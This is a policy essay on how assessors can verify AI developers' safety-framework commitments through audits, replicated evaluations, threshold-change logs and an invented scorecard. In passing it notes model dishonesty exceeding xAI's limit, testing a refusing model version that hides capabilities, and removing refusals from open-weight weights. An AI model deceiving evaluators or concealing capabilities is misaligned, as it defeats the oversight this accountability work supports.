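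Scoring companies' written frameworks is a good way to find out what they have promised, but it can't show whether they keep those promises. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Stelling and colleagues cite this lapse as an example of what their scores leave out. A company gets credit for a promise to halt as soon as it writes the promise down, whether or not a model ever comes near the threshold. This limitation matters because the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed".

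In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded the conduct of 16 companies against eight commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team then settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia 50%, Cohere 43% and Inflection 37%.

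The scoring method treats a duty that didn't apply as fulfilled. The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but many satisfied these indicators "vacuously" because they made no audio or image models. Cohere received all four available points. If it got them because it had nothing to mark, its score on the duties that did apply was 9 out of 26, or 35%.

Missing evidence had the opposite effect and counted as zero. Eleven companies, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia, scored nothing for protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. (The study's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%. Only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds.)

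Wang and colleagues also describe how the White House changed which models its commitments covered. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The September version, which Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and five others joined, covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under that wording, a developer behind the frontier has duties every time it improves on its own best model, so it would not be necessary to decide who counts as a frontier developer, a question the Seoul text left open.

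The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments graded companies on both what their policies say and what they do. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six of the sixteen companies got an F. The tracker counts a missing policy as a failure however weak the company's models are, which is right for a duty that applies before any threshold is reached. But a single letter grade doesn't show how much of it is due to a missed deadline, vague thresholds, or a promise that nobody has tested.

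The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest assessment. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators with no fixed weights. The safety frameworks area covers the text of those frameworks, and the risk assessment area covers tests that companies have carried out. Overall grades ranged from C+ for Anthropic, with 2.66 points out of 4.3, to F for Mistral, with 0.33. The institute applies the same standards to companies of every size and can't verify what they report.

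Mistral got an F for risk assessment partly because the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. A harmless model is therefore not enough to earn a good grade in that category. The reviewers were less consistent in how they treated the absence of reported incidents. Some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

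| Assessment | What it grades | Range of results | A duty that never came into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Text of frameworks | 8% to 34% | Earns full credit for the wording |
| Wang and colleagues | Conduct that companies disclose | 13% to 83% | Can count as fulfilled |
| The Midas Project | Text, and whether companies published it | F to B- | Has no separate grade |
| Future of Life Institute | Text and conduct | F to C+ | Each reviewer decides |

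### A framework for models that are still weak

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best. It replaces most of the expensive testing with cheap public benchmarks until a model exceeds a limit.

1. The developer sets a general capability threshold, a list of maximum scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR leaves the limits blank and suggests setting them conservatively below the best models of early 2024.
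2. It sets pre-hazard thresholds, which are similar limits on benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. These should be well below the scores of human experts and the reference models.
3. It tests its most advanced models against both sets of limits during development and before release. It also checks that it hasn't given them special training on biological data.
4. It uses the results to forecast how much training compute would take a model past each limit.
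5. Every three to six months, it gives an outside auditor its scores and its forecasts.
6. It publishes the scores whenever it releases a model.
7. If a model reaches any one of the limits, a named person or team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the staff that the full measures apply immediately.

The full measures begin with a thorough evaluation that assumes an attacker who has the model's weights and is willing to fine-tune it. An outside organisation takes part in the final decision about which dangers the developer can rule out. The developer repeats the process every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts further frontier development. METR warns that these measures may not be adequate for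 the most advanced models.

Unlike Naver's old trigger, the fixed limits don't move with the frontier. The range of benchmarks can also catch a model that Magic's single programming score would miss.

A developer can easily forecast when it will reach a threshold by extrapolating from its earlier models, but the forecast can easily be wrong. Suppose its last three models used 1 × 10^23, 4 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 operations and scored 30%, 38% and 46% on a biology benchmark with a threshold of 58%. Each fourfold increase in compute added eight points, so the next twelve points should take about eight times as much compute, or 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the developer quadruples its compute every year, it would reach the threshold in 18 months. If better prompting then adds five points to the latest model's score, that falls to ten and a half months. If the developer switches to another developer's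 open-weight model, the forecast is useless. An auditor who sees new figures every three to six months could catch the effect of better prompting, but a change of base model should require a new forecast immediately.

The template's reference scores are old. They all come from models released in 2024.

| Field | Benchmark | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | ProtocolQA | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
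| Biology | BioLP-Bench | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Cyberattacks | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

If limits were set below these scores, almost any company building on a recent open-weight model would already exceed them and have to start the full measures immediately. That may be too cautious, since nobody thought GPT-4o could guide a novice through making a weapon. But raising the limits each year to keep them just below the leading models' scores would be worse, because the trigger would then move with the frontier.

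A better update would use the strongest models whose developers have convincingly ruled out dangerous capabilities. In biology, those are probably models from before Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic said it could rule out the danger more clearly for all its earlier models. A developer assessing its own model would run it and one of these models under the same conditions. METR's current figures come from mixed conditions. The ProtocolQA scores for o1-preview and GPT-4o combine 32 answers to each question, while the BioLP-Bench scores allow only one. The LiveCodeBench figure covers problems from April to June 2024, so a score on a later set isn't directly comparable. The same problem affects Magic's 50% trigger, which is just above that figure.

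Some of the benchmarks need replacing as well. OpenAI's o1 already scored 91.8% on MMLU, the template's general knowledge test. The Future of Life Institute lists a score of 96% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench, which METR suggests as an option for testing cyberattack capability. Once the leading models score near the maximum, a test can still identify weak models, but it can't measure how close a stronger one is to being dangerous. When a developer changes benchmarks, it should publish results on both the old and new ones for at least one release. Otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the margin grew because the model is safer or because the test is harder.

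### Deadlines and believable margins

Assessors can most easily check whether a company met its standing duties on time. METR already does this for one duty by listing signatories without a framework, and an assessor could do the same for promised test reports, audits and reviews. The record would show whether the company can keep a schedule and has anyone responsible for doing so. Most of these duties take a small developer days or weeks of staff time. The obvious ways to cheat are to publish a thin document or to replace an old one without changing its date. Naver's reissued PDF, which still carries its 2024 date, shows why assessors should keep their own copies, even if Naver had no bad intent. Punctuality is also weak evidence about whether a company would give up revenue.

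A published margin is more informative because it shows how far a model is from a limit and how quickly the gap is closing. For outsiders to believe it, the developer has to report not only the score but also the number of attempts, the tools available, whether it removed the model's refusals, and how people did on the same questions. For example, OpenAI's biology testing of GPT-5.5 included three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. Twelve people with PhDs also took the test, and the 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, which gives readers a baseline for interpreting a model's score.

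The developer should also report how the score changes as testers try harder. If a model scores 34% with one attempt per task, 41% with ten and 43% with a hundred, more effort would probably add little. If the scores were instead 34%, 45% and 56%, the testers stopped too early, and any of these scores would overstate the model's distance from the threshold.

Small tests can make the gap between a model's score and a threshold look more certain than it is. If a model gets 40% of 100 questions right, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 30% to 50%. With 35 tasks, the number in the Cybench set that Anthropic used, the interval would be 24% to 56%. A company with a limit of 50% could not use that result to claim that its model was safely below the limit.

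For a weak model, an engineer might produce credible benchmark results in a few weeks. Full elicitation is more expensive because it requires specialists and a lot of computing time. A company could cheat by stopping early, choosing an easy baseline or testing a different version from the one it releases. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks the last of these, reports that Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests but described the changes. A developer could also train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks. That may be a real safeguard if only the developer holds the weights, but if the weights are open, somebody might fine-tune the ability back in.

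### Tests that outsiders repeat

If an independent team repeats a rule-out evaluation and gets a much higher score, the developer's testers missed something. Repeating the evaluation is the best check on a company whose large margin comes from poor elicitation. AISI and CAISI have shown that this is practical by testing Chinese open-weight models. Governments can test smaller developers' models too. MLex reported that South Korea's science ministry tested a model from the Korean company Kakao and found that it did better on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Those comparison models are old, and safety benchmarks may measure how well a model behaves rather than what it could help an attacker do. But the ministry had the staff and tools to test a domestic developer's model, and could add harder tests of dangerous capabilities.

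The developer has to give evaluators access to the model and an engineer to answer questions, and may have to pay a fee if no one else covers it. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't need to arrange access, because evaluators can download the model and remove its refusals without asking.

A developer that keeps its weights private has more ways to influence the result. It can choose a friendly evaluator, allow only a few days for testing, or prevent publication. It can also provide a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, so that the test measures refusals instead of what the model can do. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve frameworks 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report without interference. The Future of Life Institute found that payment from developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, limits the independence of some outside testing. An assessor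 should ask who chose the evaluator, who paid, which version the evaluator received, and who could stop the report, and should give the result little weight if the developer won't answer.

### Preparing for the threshold

A company that expects to need strong security should start paying for it well in advance. Suppose it forecasts that a model will cross a capability threshold between September 2027 and June 2028, and that its security work will take nine months. To be ready by September 2027, it has to start in December 2026. An assessor could check whether it has hired the people and signed the contracts needed for that work.

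Building safeguards early comes closest, of all the evidence available in advance, to showing that a company will accept a cost, because it has to spend money before its promise strictly requires it. This is also the most expensive evidence for a small developer to provide. Filters and monitoring may be cheap, but defending weights against a capable criminal group is expensive. A company that normally releases its weights also has to prepare a way to sell access to a model while keeping the weights private.

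A company can most easily avoid this expense by forecasting a late crossing date, so the auditor should compare old forecasts with what happened. A company might also install safeguards that seem adequate but don't work. The natural remedy is to ask outsiders to try to break them, as companies already do when they hire people to attack their networks. METR suggests publishing a security roadmap with dates, which would let outsiders see any delays.

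Rehearsing the decision to halt a launch would take far fewer resources. An assessor could give the company's leaders an invented test result showing that their next product has crossed a threshold six weeks before launch. The leaders would have to decide what to do, using the company's real contracts and revenue forecasts. The exercise would take senior staff about a day, plus preparation, and would reveal whether anyone has the authority to stop the launch, who can overrule that person, and whether the company has promised the model to a customer on terms that rule out a delay.

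These uncertainties exist even at large companies. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. G42 has an advantage here because its framework sets up a governance board with four specified members, including the general counsel. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 75%, the best score for escalation procedures, for promising regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Practicing an emergency response isn't quite the same as practicing turning down revenue, but Nvidia could do both in one drill.

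Saying "we would stop" is easy in a rehearsal because everyone knows that no money is at stake. A company could also choose a minor product or write the answers beforehand. The assessor can limit this by choosing the product and checking six months later whether the company fixed the problems the rehearsal exposed. Even then, a good rehearsal shows that the company *could* stop, but is much weaker evidence that it would. If Cohere postponed an important model because it had regressed on a safety test, its customers would have better evidence of that than any rehearsal could provide, even though the delay had nothing to do with a catastrophic risk.

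### Whether the thresholds moved

A log of framework changes takes little effort to keep and can show whether a company moves its limits when its models get close to them, but each entry has to include the company's best score at the time. The following log is invented.

| Date | Limit | Best model's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| July 2026 | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
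| August 2026 | 65% | 44% | 21 points |

The log shows that the margin was shrinking fast until the company raised the limit. Somebody who saw only the current framework and the latest score in August would miss this and think that the company had a wide margin. The company may have had a good reason for raising the limit, such as new evidence that the benchmark exaggerated the danger, but it should have to give that reason.

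xAI's framework followed a similar sequence. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August left them out. xAI didn't break a promise by doing this, since the draft applied only to models that weren't yet in development. But an assessor who knew the order of events would have good reason to ask whether xAI dropped the thresholds because its model had passed them.

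Under METR's template, a committee approves each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the change along with links to earlier versions. A company could still get around the log by keeping the limit and changing the test, for example by using harder problems, allowing fewer attempts or redefining a term such as "meaningful". The log should therefore cover testing methods and definitions as well as limits.

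### A scorecard with four verdicts

An assessor can tell whether a company keeps a promise only when a situation tests that promise, so they shouldn't record an untested promise as kept. Four possible verdicts are enough to avoid this error.

- *Kept when tested* means that the duty fell due and the evidence shows that the company fulfilled it.
- *Untested* means that the condition hasn't arisen, and that outsiders have good evidence that it hasn't.
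- *Broken* means that the duty fell due and the company didn't fulfil it.
- *Cannot be determined* means that outsiders don't know whether the condition arose, or whether the company acted.

The requirement of good evidence for an "untested" verdict matters most for developers behind the frontier. A company's statement that its models are weak is not enough.

Take an invented developer called Fenwick, which has released four models and made ten promises.

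| Fenwick's promise | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by 1 March 2025 | Published on 20 February | Kept when tested |
| Test every model before release | Dated results for all four | Kept when tested |
| Publish the scores with every release | Three on time, one five weeks late | Broken |
| Use full elicitation | No description of the method | Cannot be determined |
| Add safeguards if a model scores 45% in biology | Fenwick's best score is 31%, and outsiders got 34% on the same 400 questions | Untested |
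| Delay release if those safeguards aren't ready | The same | Untested |
| Add safeguards if a model scores 50% on cyberattacks | Fenwick reports 38%, but no outsider has repeated the test | Cannot be determined |
| Protect the weights from insiders | A general statement | Cannot be determined |
| Have an outside audit every year | One fell due, and the auditor published a report | Kept when tested |
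| Log all changes to the framework | Two changes, both in the log and matching archived copies | Kept when tested |

The biology result supports the label "untested" because outsiders repeated it and the gap is larger than the sampling error, which is about five points with 400 questions. The cyber score also seems to leave a wide margin, but Fenwick doesn't explain how hard it tried to get a high score.

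Outsiders know of only five of the ten promises on Fenwick's scorecard that were tested. Fenwick kept four of these and broke the other by delivering a document late. It could still advertise a 90% record by counting one breach in all ten promises. None of the promises that depend on a dangerous capability is known to have been tested, so the scorecard gives a customer some reason to trust Fenwick's administration but no reason yet to expect Fenwick to delay a valuable product.

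The count of breaches is even more misleading when comparing companies. A rival could make the same promises except those about publishing scores, audits and logging changes, then publish its framework on time and disclose nothing afterwards. With no known breaches, it would beat Fenwick on a plain count, but the scorecard would show one promise kept and six that cannot be determined.

Fenwick can improve some of its verdicts by itself. If it paid for an outside cyber test and the score stayed well below 50%, its cyber promise would move to "untested". But no number of rehearsals can move a promise about a threshold from "untested" to "kept" before a model reaches that threshold. The assessor should not combine the verdicts into a single percentage, because ten reports delivered on time would then make up for one broken promise to halt.

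Real companies fit the same categories. Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Meta appears to have kept a similar promise in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta found its Muse Spark model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, then added safeguards that Meta judged reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Because this evidence comes from Meta, an assessor might want an outside test before giving a firm verdict. xAI broke its limit on dishonesty. An assessor cannot determine whether Magic has met its benchmark trigger. Unless Z.ai and Mistral have published frameworks since June 2026, they have broken their promise to publish one, and an assessor cannot determine whether they kept their promise to halt at a threshold because neither had set a threshold.

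### The burden on firms that pose little risk

Checks like these cost money, and many developers behind the frontier have harmless models. If a company with thirty employees has to pay for tests designed for Google, it may give up a useful product without making anyone safer. Assessments that hold every company to the same standard are open to this objection. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm, and it would be a waste to run those on a model that can't answer basic questions about biology. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that governments tailor commitments to what each company does. Some of the White House's signatories hardly develop models at all, yet promised to protect model weights.

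Mistral made its own version of the objection to Axios. It said that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose business users can add the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on a few powerful companies. The point about scrutiny is a good one. Outsiders can test Mistral's models more thoroughly than Anthropic's, and Mistral should get credit whenever they do. But a customer's controls don't restrain an attacker who downloads the same weights, and a model can't be withdrawn if scrutiny after release finds a problem. Mistral would still need to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

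The burden is easier to justify if it grows as the margin shrinks. An assessor might use stages like these, although the exact dates are debatable.

| Forecast time before a model reaches the first limit | What the assessor asks for |
|---|---|
| More than two years | Standing duties, cheap benchmark scores with each release, and a log of changes |
| Six months to two years | Also full elicitation, a test by outsiders, a yearly rehearsal, and a dated plan for security and safeguards |
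| Less than six months, or no reliable forecast | Also security and safeguards that are in place and that outsiders have tried to break |

A company in the top row would need perhaps a few weeks of work for each major release. It can't reasonably ask to do less, because its claim to pose little risk depends on those scores. A company that moves to a much stronger base model would have to make a new forecast and might drop two rows. The extra work would be unwelcome, but it would come when the company knows least about what its model can do.

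Assessors can grade only the companies that made promises. If Cohere faces awkward questions about its framework while a competitor that signed nothing faces none, the next company may decide not to sign. Assessors can reduce this effect by listing the competitor too, with "no promise" in every row, and by running the outside tests on its models. Governments could also pay for the tests. A public institute that has already built a cyber or biology evaluation can run it on one more model for far less than a small company would spend building its own.
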